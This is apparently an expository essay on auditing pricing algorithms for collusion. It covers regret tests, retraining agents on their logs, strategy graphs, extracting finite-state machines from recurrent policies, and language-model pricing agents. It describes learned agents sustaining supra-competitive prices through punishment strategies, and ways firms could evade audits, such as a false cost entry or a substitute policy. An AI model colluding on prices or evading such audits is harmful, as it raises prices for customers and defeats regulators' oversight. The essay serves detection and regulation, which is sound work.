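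Regret tests add up the extra profit a seller could have made, given the prices its rivals actually charged. They don't show why the seller missed that profit. It may have kept its price high to avoid a price war, never properly tried a lower price, or optimised against a faulty estimate of demand, which *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) studies as a route to high prices.

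### Calibrated regret

In their 2024 audit, Hartline and colleagues measure forgone profit as calibrated regret, which computer scientists also call swap regret:

R = max over σ of (1/T) × Σₜ [ uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ) ]

Here pₜ is the price the seller charged in period t, and uₜ(p) is the profit it would have earned in that period at price p, given rivals' actual prices and demand. The rule σ maps each price to a single replacement, used in every period when the seller charged that price. Regret is the average gain under the best such rule.

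Take 100 periods of the standard market with only three possible prices, in which both firms always charged the same price:

| Periods | Price both firms charged | Firm 1's profit at 1.473 | At 1.70 | At 1.925 | Best replacement | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 1.925 | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.337 | 1.70 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 1.70 | 0.310 | 0.304 | 0.220 | 1.473 | 0.006 |
| 20 | 1.473 | 0.223 | 0.185 | 0.118 | None | 0 |

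Firm 1's calibrated regret is 0.7 × 0.072 + 0.1 × 0.006, or about 0.051 a period, which is 16 per cent of what it earned. The best replacement for one price doesn't depend on the replacements for the others, so an auditor of the usual 15-price market needs only 225 comparisons to find the best of more than 10¹⁷ possible rules.

A weaker standard, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's profit with what the best single price would have earned. In the example, firm 1 would have earned 0.043 more by charging 1.70 throughout. Hartline and colleagues show how a seller with private information can meet the weaker standard while keeping prices high. In their market, each buyer's valuations of the two products are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Seller 1 has a cost of 0.1 and can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges those buyers 0.30 and everyone else 0.66,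 which is also seller 2's price.

This earns seller 1 about 0.1780 a round. No single price would earn more than 0.1773, so the weaker test detects no regret. But if seller 1 replaced 0.66 with 0.60 and kept the low price for the buyers it recognises, it would gain about 0.013. Calibrated regret includes this gain because it is calculated separately for each price. Sellers can still use what they know without incurring regret. For example, a hotel that charges more on weekdays, when more business travellers are in town, has no regret if each price is the most profitable one for its day.

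The weaker standard has another problem besides private information. Mean-based algorithms rarely choose a price whose average past profit is clearly lower than another's. Bichler and colleagues prove that, in the standard pricing models they study, sellers who all use such algorithms reach the Nash price or one next to it. But in 2025, Hartline and colleagues constructed a market in which a rival that isn't mean-based keeps a mean-based seller above the equilibrium price for a constant share of all rounds. Both sellers earn more than in any competitive equilibrium, and neither has any best-in-hindsight regret in the long run.

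### Why fear of retaliation counts as regret

The regret calculation changes firm 1's price but holds firm 2's prices fixed. If firm 2 plays a grim trigger, a patient firm 1 is right to stay at 1.925 in the repeated game. Its calibrated regret is still 0.074 per period, the full one-period gain from undercutting, which is the same regret it would have if it had overlooked the lower price.

Hartline and colleagues intend this, because they regard best responding to the market as competitive and equilibria sustained by punishment as collusive. They reject policy regret for the same reason. That measure compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned under another policy after its rivals had reacted, so a seller deterred by a grim trigger would have no policy regret.

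If both sellers' calibrated regret falls towards zero, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-period game. In such an equilibrium, neither seller can gain by changing its price, even if it uses everything its own price reveals about the other's. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains that threats don't work in a single-round game because there is no later round in which to carry them out.

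The test is most sensitive to very high prices. If both firms charge 1.70, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, a firm can gain at most 0.017 by undercutting, less than a quarter of what it could gain at the monopoly price of 1.925. But at 1.70 the firms already earn 70 per cent of the extra profit that full coordination would bring. A threshold set to detect monopoly pricing could therefore miss lower prices that still do customers considerable harm.

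### Estimating profits at prices the seller didn't charge

In the examples so far, the auditor knows the demand formula, but Hartline and colleagues designed the 2024 audit for a regulator who doesn't. The seller records each period's price, the quantity it sold, and the probability its policy gave to every possible price. The audit requires that the seller actually drew each price from those probabilities, and Hartline and colleagues say the seller could prove this with modern cryptography.

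Suppose firm 1 charges 1.925 with probability 0.90, and 1.70 and the third price with probability 0.05 each, while firm 2 charges 1.925. When firm 1 charges 1.70, it sells 0.586 units. The auditor divides this by 0.05 and enters 11.7 as that period's estimate of demand at 1.70. In every other period the auditor enters zero. On average, 11.7 appears once in 20 periods, so the mean of the entries is 0.586, which is the true demand at 1.70. The auditor doesn't need to see firm 2's prices, because firm 1's random draw can't depend on what firm 2 charges in the same period.

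To turn quantities into profits, the auditor also needs the seller's cost, which is usually private. Hartline and colleagues assume only that it lies within a known range. The auditor calculates regret for every cost in the range and keeps the lowest value, called the plausible regret, so a seller fails only if no cost in the range can explain its prices. Hartline and colleagues justify this leniency by comparing it to current law, under which courts avoid ruling on what is in a seller's mind.

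The regulator sets a target r. A seller passes if its estimated plausible regret plus a margin of error is at most 2r. The margin depends on how often the seller explored, so a seller that explored too little fails even if its prices were competitive. With enough data, a seller whose true regret is at most r passes with probability 1 − α, and one whose plausible regret is at least 2r fails with the same probability. The number of periods this takes is

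T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π_min + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, p_max is the highest price, and π_min is the smallest probability the policy ever gives to any price.

In practice this number is very large. Suppose that in the 15-price market α is 0.05, every price has a probability of at least 1 per cent, and r is 0.037, so that the monopoly price just fails. The formula then requires about 120 billion periods, or more than 200,000 years at one price a minute. Even for a seller that chose its prices completely at random, it would require 3 billion periods.

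The formula is demanding because it allows for demand that changes in the worst possible way and for errors in all 225 comparisons at once. A single comparison is much easier. If each price is charged at least 1 per cent of the time, the estimated gain from replacing 1.925 with 1.70 would have a standard error of about 0.02 after 42,000 periods, against a true gain of 0.072. An auditor could reasonably use this estimate as evidence, but it would not have the formal guarantee.

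Exploration also costs the seller money. Hartline and colleagues show that a firm can adapt almost any good algorithm for the audit by making it occasionally choose a price at random. To give each of 15 prices a 1 per cent chance, the algorithm would have to choose at random in 15 per cent of periods.

### Pessimistic regret

The 2024 audit requires every possible price to have some chance of being chosen in every period. Many sensible sellers would fail it unless they changed their algorithms, because they never use some prices. A shop may charge 2.99 and never 3.00, for example. The 2025 version from Hartline and colleagues drops this requirement and makes a worst-case assumption about the prices the seller never tried.

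The assumption relies on demand not rising when the seller raises its own price. At 3.00, the shop would have sold at most what it sold at 2.99, so the untried price could have earned it at most one cent more per unit. In general, the audit assumes that an untried price would have sold as much as the nearest lower price that the seller charged with positive probability. If there is no such price, it assumes the largest possible demand. The resulting pessimistic regret is the highest consistent with the record. The audit then takes the lowest value of this regret across plausible costs, as before.

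This helps with sellers that skip a few prices, but not with one that never experiments. Suppose a firm in the three-price market always charges the Nash price of 1.473, sells 0.471 units and earns 0.223. The audit must allow for the firm selling just as many units at 1.925, for a profit of 0.436. Its pessimistic regret is therefore 0.213, although its true regret is zero. A frozen, deterministic policy could fail the audit even though it prices competitively.

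Hartline and colleagues accept this because they put the burden of proof on the seller. They prove that, when information is missing, an auditor must assume at least this much forgone profit to reliably fail sellers with lasting regret.

The audit also tests a run of prices, not the program that set them. If a seller tosses a coin to choose between a collusive algorithm and a competitive one, and the competitive one runs, the seller passes. Similarly, two sellers playing grim trigger would have no regret during a permanent price war.

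### When the auditor doesn't know the cost

The most favourable plausible cost can excuse a great deal. Take a firm in the standard market that charges 1.925 against a rival doing the same. Its true cost is 1, but the auditor doesn't know this:

| Assumed cost | Regret from charging 1.925 |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.074 |
| 1.10 | 0.050 |
| 1.20 | 0.031 |
| 1.53 | 0 |

If the firm's cost were 1.53, the full monopoly price of 1.925 would be its one-period best reply. An auditor who knows the cost to within 10 per cent would still find most of the regret, but one whose range of possible costs extends to 1.53 would not flag that price.

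Hartline and colleagues tested whether learning algorithms produce prices of this kind on their own. They used the market of the two-price seller above, with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 and prices in steps of 0.05. The most profitable competitive equilibrium is 0.50 for seller 1 and 0.55 for seller 2. Both sellers used Q-learning without memory and explored in 1 per cent of rounds. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, the sellers usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65.

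Seller 1's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.1, but about 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, an auditor would flag the seller if they knew the true cost, but not if they thought 0.3 was plausible. Better estimates of regret wouldn't solve the problem, because on this price grid 0.60 is the best reply to 0.65 for any cost between about 0.21 and 0.31.

The experiment is less reassuring about the audit itself. A seller that steadily charges 0.60 against 0.65 forgoes only about 0.006 in profit a round, so roughly half of the estimated 0.012 must come from exploration, noise or runs that ended at other prices. Hartline and colleagues also compare the estimates directly with the threshold, leaving out the audit's formal margin of error. The sellers charged each unfavoured price only about once in 1,900 rounds, so at 95 per cent confidence that margin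 would be about 150, and no seller could have passed if it had been included.

Hartline and colleagues propose handling unknown costs with the two approaches American courts use in antitrust cases. A per se rule forbids a practice outright, and they would apply one to any seller that fails the audit. Under the rule of reason, which considers the circumstances of a case, a regulator could investigate which costs are realistic. They also suggest requiring outside pricing software to log the cost each seller enters. This would have caught the sellers in the experiment, whose software had the correct costs, but it would not catch a seller that enters a false cost.

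### High prices with only one seller at fault

Each seller's regret is calculated separately, so one seller can pass while the other fails. This happens in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' example of high prices without threats. The seller that learns to charge just under 1 has almost no regret. The seller with the fixed price distribution earns about 0.37 a period but could have earned nearly 1 by slightly undercutting the learner every time, so its regret is about 0.6.

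Arunachaleswaran and colleagues would consider widening the definition of algorithmic collusion to cover this case. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, argues that it isn't collusion, because collusion requires at least two sellers to participate and here only one is pricing non-competitively. The other is learning the best price, as any good pricing algorithm should when it faces stable demand. If this counted as collusion, a seller would have no clear way to avoid colluding.

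Arunachaleswaran and colleagues consider a pricing rule reasonable if neither seller could gain by replacing its software. Hartline replies that competition means an equilibrium of the one-period game, and that optimising over the whole repeated game is the behaviour regulators need to curb. Under the definition of collusion used here, Hartline is right about the label because neither seller punishes the other, but customers still pay close to the monopoly price.

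An auditor's main difficulty is that a seller manipulating its rival and a seller that prices badly can leave the same record. Hartline (2026), in the review *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, calls both non-competitive and would regulate both. This goes further than current law, which doesn't require firms to be good at setting prices. Hartline and colleagues argue that the burden is small because good algorithms are readily available and a profit-seeking firm has no reason to use a bad one. The burden would be heavier for a small shop that picks a price and leaves it alone.

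Failing the audit is therefore evidence of uncompetitive pricing or poor records, but does not by itself show collusion. High regret for both sellers would be some evidence of collusion, because a learner facing one badly run competitor should have little regret of its own.

The audit allows sellers to react to one another, unlike proposals to ban pricing software from using or exchanging information about rivals. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such bans would also rule out useful learning. In their simplified example, three actions yield 0.5, −1 and 0 in each of the first 50 rounds and −1, 1 and 0 in each of the next 50, so no single action earns more than zero overall. A learner with no calibrated regret has to play the first action throughout the first half, which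 earns 25. In the second half it can stay with that action for at most 25 rounds before switching to the second action, so it finishes with at least 25.

The learner earns more than any fixed action because its choices track changes around it. Hartline and colleagues prove that, in some games, a learner of this kind always produces such useful information when it plays against another gradual learner. They concede that their games are worst cases and may not resemble real markets. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat every dependence between two sellers' prices as suspicious.

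### Retraining an agent on its own log

Calibrated regret does not account for what rivals would do next, but Courthoud proposed a test that tries to. If two agents reached high prices by learning at the same time, each may have missed a better strategy because its partner kept changing. An investigator can therefore freeze one agent, retrain the other from the start, and see whether the retrained agent finds a more profitable policy.

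Retraining raised profits both for Courthoud's self-punishing agents, which saw only their own last price, and for agents that saw both firms' last prices. The latter had to learn policies more elaborate than a simple undercut because the frozen rival could retaliate. As a control, Courthoud retrained an agent against a rival that always charged the Nash price. The agent kept charging the competitive price and found no more profitable policy.

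A regulator could hardly order such a test in a real market, because the retrained firm would lose money while it explored and its rivals would have to stop learning. Courthoud therefore designed a version that uses only one firm's log:

1. For each combination of last period's prices and the firm's next price, look up the profit that followed and the prices that came next.
2. Use these records as a model of the market, and calculate the policy with the highest discounted profit.
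3. Run the new policy against the actual rival and compare its prices and profits with the old ones.

The calculation in step 2 is the one researchers use to find an exact best response to a frozen policy, except that the rival's responses come from the log. The investigator has to decide how much of the log to use. Including older records reduces noise, but the rival may have changed since then. Courthoud used only the most recent record for each combination.

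For agents that saw only their own past prices, the new policies charged more competitive prices. Their profits also seemed higher, but varied a lot. For agents that saw both firms' prices, the move to lower prices was clearer, but profits were not significantly higher. Courthoud suggests that these policies had overfitted to chance patterns in the log. In the competitive control, the new policy again brought no improvement.

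The profit results matter because the test is meant to reveal a better strategy, and a policy that lowers prices without earning more isn't better. Old records are a likely reason such a policy earns no more. After a million periods, each agent in these simulations explores 1.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, a given random price by the rival followed by a given random price by the firm occurs about once in 75,000 periods. Many of the "most recent" records must therefore date from much earlier, when the rival still chose many of its prices at random.

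The control is also easy, because a rival that always charges the same price leaves no reactions in the log that could be misread. Two learners that had settled near the Nash price after normal training would have been a better check on false alarms.

### Rivals that react slowly or remember more

Even with a perfect model of the rival, retraining and calibrated regret can disagree:

| Firm 1's price | Rival's policy | Calibrated regret | Retraining with a perfect model |
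|---|---|---|---|
| 1.925 | Always 1.925 | 0.074 | Finds that undercutting pays |
| 1.925 | Grim trigger | 0.074 | Finds nothing better |
| 1.473 | Always 1.473 | 0 | Finds nothing better |
| 1.473 | Tit-for-tat | 0 | Finds that raising the price pays |

Retraining misses the grim trigger because the threat of punishment makes deviating unprofitable. Courthoud's test relies on learned collusion being imperfect, which it was in nearly all the Q-learning pairs for which researchers have calculated exact best responses. Better algorithms that learned a true equilibrium would pass the test. Calibrated regret flags those algorithms, but it also flags firms that face no threat.

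In the last row, a firm stuck at the Nash price would lose 0.105 in profit for one period by charging 1.925, and its rival would then copy the high price. Retraining finds this more profitable strategy even though the logged prices were competitive, so an investigator should check whether the new policy raises or lowers prices.

Neither test covers every case, so an auditor learns more by running both. High regret suggests a threat that works if there is no better strategy, but it suggests poor learning or a threat that doesn't deter if a better strategy is easy to find.

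That reading requires an accurate model of the rival, and hidden memory can make the model inaccurate. Courthoud's reconstruction assumes that the rival's next price depends only on the last period's prices, which was true of the simulated agents. Suppose a recurrent rival waits one period after an undercut and then charges 1.473 for four periods. Firm 1 undercuts once and returns to 1.925, so just before the retaliation starts, both last prices are 1.925, as in an ordinary period. The next ordinary period therefore overwrites the record of the retaliation's start, and the model predicts that undercutting has no consequences.

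At a discount factor of 0.95, the best policy under the model would be to undercut every second period, for a predicted total profit of 7.51 instead of the 6.75 from keeping the price high. Against the real rival, this policy would set off repeated price wars. The investigator would see lower prices without higher profits, the same pattern that Courthoud attributes to overfitting. Hartline raises a similar objection to the Q-learners themselves, which treat one round of history as a full description of the market even when the rival's strategy depends on more than that round.

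The investigator could give the model a longer history, but the data would soon be too sparse. With the five prices in Courthoud's market, one period of history gives 125 combinations of past and current prices, and three periods give 78,125. A recurrent network could summarise the history instead, but it would have the same few undercuts to learn from.

Calibrated regret avoids this problem because it doesn't require a model of the rival. The policy's recorded probabilities already reflect its hidden state in each period, and the rival's reactions affect the calculation only through the quantities sold.

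This advantage disappears if the auditor has to estimate the probabilities by pooling prices from neighbouring periods. Hartline and colleagues' guarantee for pooling requires the policy to change very slowly. Even if no probability moves by more than one in a million per round, their bound allows an error of about 0.04 in a log of a million rounds with 15 prices. A recurrent policy that starts a price war can move almost all its probability from the price 1.925 to 1.473 in a single period, so the auditor needs the probabilities that the policy produced at the time.

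## Examining a frozen policy beyond what the log shows

A firm that always charges 1.925 and a firm playing a grim trigger can leave identical logs. An auditor can distinguish them with a single query by giving each frozen policy a history in which the rival has just undercut. The first policy still charges 1.925, while the grim trigger charges 1.473.

By querying the policy, the auditor can choose which deviations to test instead of waiting for exploration or a failed price feed to produce them. The log still provides realistic starting histories and a way to check that the firm handed over the right policy.

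### Replaying a log with one price changed

Querying a memory-one policy takes only a pair of prices. For a recurrent policy, the auditor first recreates the hidden state by feeding the log to the network, then changes one past price and sees what happens. No published audit of pricing agents seems to have used the following procedure, but it needs only standard tools:

1. Start the frozen network from a known hidden state and feed it the logged inputs in order. If its output doesn't match the logged prices, the model version or the inputs are wrong.
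2. At a chosen period, record the probability of each possible next price.
3. Go back k periods, replace the rival's price with an undercut, and feed in the rest of the record again.
4. Record the new probabilities and calculate their total variation distance from the original ones.
5. Repeat for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, from many different periods.

The largest k with a distance above zero shows how long an undercut keeps affecting the price. If the network gives exact probabilities, the distance has no sampling error. For the punishment timer with a decay factor of 0.8, the distance is 1 for the first four lags and 0 from the fifth.

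The auditor also has to decide what happened between the undercut and the present. In the log, both firms kept charging 1.925, but after a real undercut the policy might have retaliated. The auditor can keep the later prices as logged, recompute the firm's own prices, or recompute both firms' prices. The table shows for how many periods an undercut would appear to lower the price, if both firms use the same policy:

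| Policy | Later prices as logged | Own prices recomputed | Both firms' prices recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.925 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One-period punishment | 1 | No limit | 1 |
| Grim trigger with one period of memory | 1 | No limit | No limit |
| Four-period timer | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Keeping the logged prices isolates what the hidden state remembers, but it misses most of the grim trigger's punishment, which lasts only because each low price leads to the next. Recomputing only the firm's own prices makes the one-period punishment seem endless, because that punishment ends only after both firms have charged 1.473, and the rival's logged price stays at 1.925. Recomputing both firms' prices avoids these errors but requires the rival's policy as well. The test is then a forced deviation that starts from a real history.

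Every input has to be consistent with the altered price. If the network also takes its own sales as an input, the auditor must lower those too, or the network will receive a history that no market could produce. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul and colleagues, 2021) cites a similar criticism of research that alters the screen images given to game-playing networks, which is that the altered images may be nonsensical.

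Even a consistent history may lie outside the training data. Two networks that settled at a price of 1.925 may never have encountered an undercut after 5,000 quiet periods in training, so their response to one is an extrapolation. The response still matters because a rival that undercut them would face it, but it is weaker evidence that training produced a punishment. The auditor should therefore also test price rises of the same size, and compare the networks' responses in these tests with their responses to any real undercuts in the log.

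Changing one price at a time can miss a policy that retaliates only after a second offence. With 50 lags and 14 alternative prices, each starting period has 700 single changes and 240,100 pairs of changes, which are feasible to test on a small network, but about 54 million combinations of three changes. An auditor who can read the hidden state can narrow the search by looking for traces there that don't yet affect the price. The punishment timer leaves such a trace after the price has returned to 1.925.

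The closest published test is in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space* (Crayton, 2026), which uses small recurrent networks that play two-action repeated games. One task lists each network's action after every opponent history of up to three rounds, including the empty history, for a total of 15. If the opponent could choose among 15 prices instead of two actions, the list would cover 3,616 histories.

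### Strategy graphs

For memory-one policies, the auditor can examine every response at once. Eschenbaum and Meylahn represent two frozen, deterministic policies as a strategy graph. Each node is a possible pair of last-period prices, and an arrow leads from it to the pair the firms would charge next. All paths end in an attractor, which is a fixed pair of prices or a repeating cycle. If the graph has several separate parts, Eschenbaum and Meylahn take the largest and measure:

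- Maximum betweenness: for each state outside the attractor, count the states whose path to the attractor passes through it, including the state itself. The maximum betweenness is the highest count.
- Attractor in-degree: the number of arrows that enter an attractor state, including those from the attractor itself, averaged over the attractor's states.
- Average path length: the mean number of steps to the attractor, counting zero for states already in it.

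With three prices (Nash, midpoint and monopoly), two firms have nine possible states. If both firms always charge the Nash price, every state leads directly to the attractor, "both Nash". Each of the other eight states lies only on the path that starts from it, so the maximum betweenness is 1.

Now suppose both firms use the one-period punishment. "Both monopoly" is the attractor, and seven of the other eight states lead to "both Nash", from which play returns to "both monopoly". The punishment state lies on its own path and on seven others, so the maximum betweenness is 8. Eschenbaum and Meylahn use these two graphs to introduce their measures. Two more cases, worked out in the same way, show where the measures can mislead:

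| Policy of both firms | Maximum betweenness | Attractor in-degree | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the Nash price | 1 | 9 | 0.89 |
| One-period punishment | 8 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| Best reply to the rival's last price | 3 | 4 | 1.44 |

Under a grim trigger, "both monopoly" leads only to itself and no other state leads to it. The other eight states all lead directly to "both Nash" and form the largest part of the graph, so the firms appear competitive. Eschenbaum and Meylahn acknowledge this problem and report that their learned policies rarely have this structure. Measuring the graph around the highest-price attractor doesn't help, because no punishment path leads back to it. But if a price log shows the firms charging the monopoly price every day, and the graph shows that any departure would end this permanently, the auditor has found the grim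 trigger.

The last row of the table is a possible false alarm. Two firms that each charge the best reply to the other's last price end up at the Nash price and never punish each other, yet all three of their measures fall within the ranges for partially collusive equilibria. This behaviour isn't an equilibrium, so it isn't among the 101 from which Eschenbaum and Meylahn derived the measures, but a trained program could easily behave this way.

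They then tested the measures on 1,800 pairs of Q-learners in the 15-price market, trained at six discount factors. The correlations with the profit index were:

| Measure | All 1,800 pairs | Discount factor 0.1 | Discount factor 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum betweenness | +0.67 | +0.06 | +0.73 |
| Attractor in-degree | −0.67 | +0.05 | −0.56 |
| Average path length | +0.57 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

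The correlations across all 1,800 pairs partly reflect differences between patient and impatient agents. An auditor comparing firms in one market would usually be closer to the last column, where maximum betweenness is still informative but path length is much less so. Among the pairs in that column with a profit index above 0.8, the median betweenness was 223 out of a possible 224, so in a typical pair nearly every route back to the usual prices passed through a single state.

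Maximum betweenness had a similar correlation with the profit index, +0.66, for a different Q-learning algorithm. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn rematched 500 pairs of agents, the new pairs charged nearly competitive prices, with an average profit index of 0.14, but their maximum betweenness still averaged 89. Within this group, its correlation with the index was only +0.06. The policies apparently kept bottlenecks from their old pairings after the high prices had gone.

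A bottleneck also doesn't prove deterrence, because the study compares the measures with profits and doesn't test whether deviating is profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that almost no pairs of similar agents played best responses to each other. Eschenbaum and Meylahn recommend the graph as a first screen and offer no cut-off for collusion. Its main advantage is that it requires no information about costs, demand or the competitive price.

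### Labelling attractors by price

Without labels, the graph doesn't show whether the attractor is a high price or a low one. Zhou's *Beyond Price Traces* (2026), as Eschenbaum and Meylahn describe it, classifies attractors by their price and by the number of states that lead to them. An anonymous technical disclosure, *Policy-Graph Audit Method for Algorithmic Collusion Detection in Multi-Agent Pricing Systems* (2026), outlines a similar calculation. The calculation scores each attractor's average price against the Nash and joint-profit levels, weights the score by the share of states that lead to the attractor, and adds up the excess above a threshold.

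The labels identify a grim trigger's monopoly price immediately, but the weighting gives it little weight because only one state in nine leads to that price in the small market, and only one in 225 in the standard one. Two firms that charge the monopoly price every day would get a total risk score near zero. The auditor should therefore report a separate score for the attractor that appears in the log.

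Zhou also studies ways to remove high-price attractors. *Attractor Surgery for Post-Training Repair of Collusive Pricing Policies* (2026), another anonymous disclosure, removes them by editing the Q-table. In every state on a high-price cycle, the method makes the one-period best reply the preferred action. It then rebuilds the graph and checks it again.

The second check matters in the nine-state market, where the first edit to the one-period punishment makes both firms charge the midpoint price after "both monopoly". They then punish each other at the Nash price, return to the monopoly price, and repeat the cycle. Keeping them at the Nash price takes a second edit. Neural networks are harder to edit because they have no separate entry for each state. Crayton gave a language model the weights of 18 recurrent networks, each with one wrong response, and the model repaired only 4.

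A strategy graph can include inputs besides prices. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), each node also contains a demand signal. Because demand is random, a node can lead to several others, and play settles into a group of nodes that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) finds that impatient Q-learners cut prices in booms and raise them in downturns, but only if they remember past prices. An auditor who left demand out of the graph could mistake these price cuts during booms for punishment.

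### Turning a recurrent network into a finite machine

With a recurrent policy, the nodes would have to include the hidden state, which has no finite list of values. One way around this is to replace the network with a finite automaton that behaves almost identically. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, do this in five steps:

1. Run the trained network and record its hidden states.
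2. Train a second network to compress each hidden state into a short code and reconstruct the state from it. Every entry of the code must be −1, 0 or 1, so a code with eight entries has at most 6,561 values.
3. Insert this second network into the memory loop, so that only the code passes from one period to the next. If performance falls, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
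4. Run the combined network and list every code it uses, the action that goes with it, and the code that follows each input.
5. Merge codes that lead to the same behaviour.

Inputs such as images need a second compressor, but prices from a fixed grid don't.

The resulting machines can be very small. In one test, a network had to decide whether a string contained an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. The extracted machine had 316 states before merging and 4, the correct number, afterwards. For the video game Pong, 3 states were enough for a perfect score.

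In a pricing machine, a four-period punishment would appear as a chain of four states in which the firm charges 1.473. An undercut would lead from the "normal" state into the chain, and the last state would lead back to "normal". If the firm punishes repeat offenders for longer, another undercut during the punishment would lead to a longer chain.

If the code is too coarse, it can change how long the punishment lasts. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) describes a common conflict in which two hidden states share a group, but the same input sends them to different groups. In the punishment timer, for example, it is natural to group the values 1, 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512, because the agent charges 1.473 at each of them. After one more period, the first three stay in the group and the fourth leaves it. If the reconstruction replaces them all with their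 average, 0.74, the next value is 0.59, which is still in the group, so the timer never leaves and the four-period punishment becomes a grim trigger.

### Checking the machine after deviations

An overall accuracy score can hide an error of this kind. If a rival undercuts once in 1,000 periods and the punishment lasts four, a machine that never punishes still predicts the firm's price correctly 99.6 per cent of the time. Koul and colleagues had a similar problem in Breakout, where the original network scored 773 and the best extracted version scored 423. The extracted version failed to reproduce a rare action, the button press needed to continue after clearing the first board.

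To collect more varied data, Koul and colleagues made the network choose random actions 30 per cent of the time during part of each game. An auditor can instead force undercuts from many points in the log, and should check the machine separately on the periods after each undercut. The machine should reproduce both the network's first response and the length of the punishment.

Danesh and colleagues found that merging states can make a machine harder to understand, because situations that look very different to a person end up in one state. A pricing machine might combine a punishment with a price cut after weak demand if the same behavior follows both. They keep the unmerged machine and simplify its diagram, for example by drawing an unbranched sequence as one arrow. They then remove branches one at a time and test whether performance falls. In all seven Atari games they studied, the policy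 could ignore the screen completely without a meaningful drop in score.

An auditor needs to change that last test before using it on a punishment. While both firms keep to the high price, the branch that starts a price war is never used, so removing it has no effect and the auditor would conclude that it is unnecessary. The auditor should instead test the policy with and without the branch against a new rival trained to exploit the policy. If that rival earns more from undercutting when the branch is gone, the branch was helping to deter undercutting.

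### Later extraction methods and repeated games

Later methods can extract machines from policies that randomise. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020), in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*, combine the extracted machine with a model of its environment and use software to check whether the combination meets a formal requirement. If the check fails, they give the machine more states or retrain the network. An auditor could use the same approach to check whether a policy has at least a 90 per cent probability of cutting its price within two periods of being undercut.

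*Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that need only the network's inputs and actions. One merges histories that lead to statistically similar behaviour. The other trains a new network with a chosen number of memory states, which avoids the very large number of possible codes in Koul and colleagues' method. On single-agent planning problems, machines with 3 to 20 states usually performed nearly as well as the original networks.

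The results were worse on some harder problems, where one policy had to work in many environments. In one of these, the drop in performance disappeared when Hudák and colleagues removed the limit on memory. Seeking the smallest possible machine is therefore risky, since three states are too few to time a four-period punishment exactly. Training may also affect extraction. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, found that continuing to train a network after it had learned its task compressed its hidden states and made extraction easier.

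Crayton's study is the nearest application to repeated games. Its networks have 1,218 weights and carry out known strategies, such as tit-for-tat and the grim trigger. A language model that read only the weights recovered the correct state machine in 62 of 66 attempts. A machine counted as correct if it matched the network on every opponent sequence of up to ten rounds. A simple search that only queried the networks, and was told how many states to look for, recovered 5 of 8 machines with 16 queries and all 8 with 256.

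These networks play games with two actions, and Crayton either built their strategies into the weights or trained the networks to copy them. Nobody appears to have extracted a finite-state machine from recurrent agents that learned to charge high prices on their own. One could instead train such a machine from the start, as *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) does with 16 states. An auditor could then read the strategy directly.

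If extraction works, the auditor can use dynamic programming to find the most profitable deviation against the machine. The machine only approximates the original network, so the auditor should then test that deviation on the network itself.

### Policies that randomise, use continuous prices or keep learning

If a policy randomises, each state can lead to several others, so no single path leads back to the attractor and the betweenness count doesn't apply. An auditor can still replay altered histories, because the distance compares probabilities. With continuous prices, the auditor has to test a sample and could miss a policy that reacts only to undercuts of a certain size. Eschenbaum and Meylahn warn that sampling or compressing the states may leave out the responses that reveal a punishment.

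A policy that is still learning is harder to examine, because a frozen copy doesn't show how the policy would update after an undercut. The auditor can query copies saved at different dates, or let a copy keep learning in a simulated market. The simulation has to reproduce demand and the rival's behaviour well enough for the copy to learn what the original would have learned.

### Proving that the queried policy set the prices

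All of these methods fail if the firm hands over a different policy from the one it used. Eschenbaum and Meylahn say that an authority would have to verify the policy, but they don't propose a way to do it. Replaying the log gives a partial check, since the frozen network should reproduce the recorded prices. But if a grim trigger produced 10,000 periods at 1.925, a harmless policy that always charges 1.925 would reproduce them too. Periods with real undercuts and recorded action probabilities are much better tests, because a different network is unlikely to respond to undercuts in the same way or match the probabilities to several decimal places.

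A firm could also be required to file a cryptographic hash of each model version, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. This would prove that the firm had not edited the model since filing it, but not that the model set the prices. To prove that, the auditor would have to monitor the computer that runs the model or obtain a cryptographic proof of each calculation, much as Hartline and colleagues suggest for proving that a seller drew its prices from the stated probabilities.

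The auditor should query the whole pricing system, because the network may be only one part of it. Other software might impose a minimum price, let a manager override the network, or switch to a second model when a rival undercuts. In the last case, the network could pass every test described here while the second model punished the rival.

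## Language-model agents that carry their history as text

A language model that sets prices keeps no hidden state between periods and its weights stay fixed, so the firm's software has to put the history into the prompt. This history usually consists of a table of recent prices and profits, plus notes the model wrote in the previous period. The model then chooses a price and writes new notes for the next period.

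The table is a fixed window. The notes work more like the state of a recurrent network, because each version depends on the previous version and the latest prices. An undercut that has dropped out of a 20-period table can still affect the price if the notes mention it.

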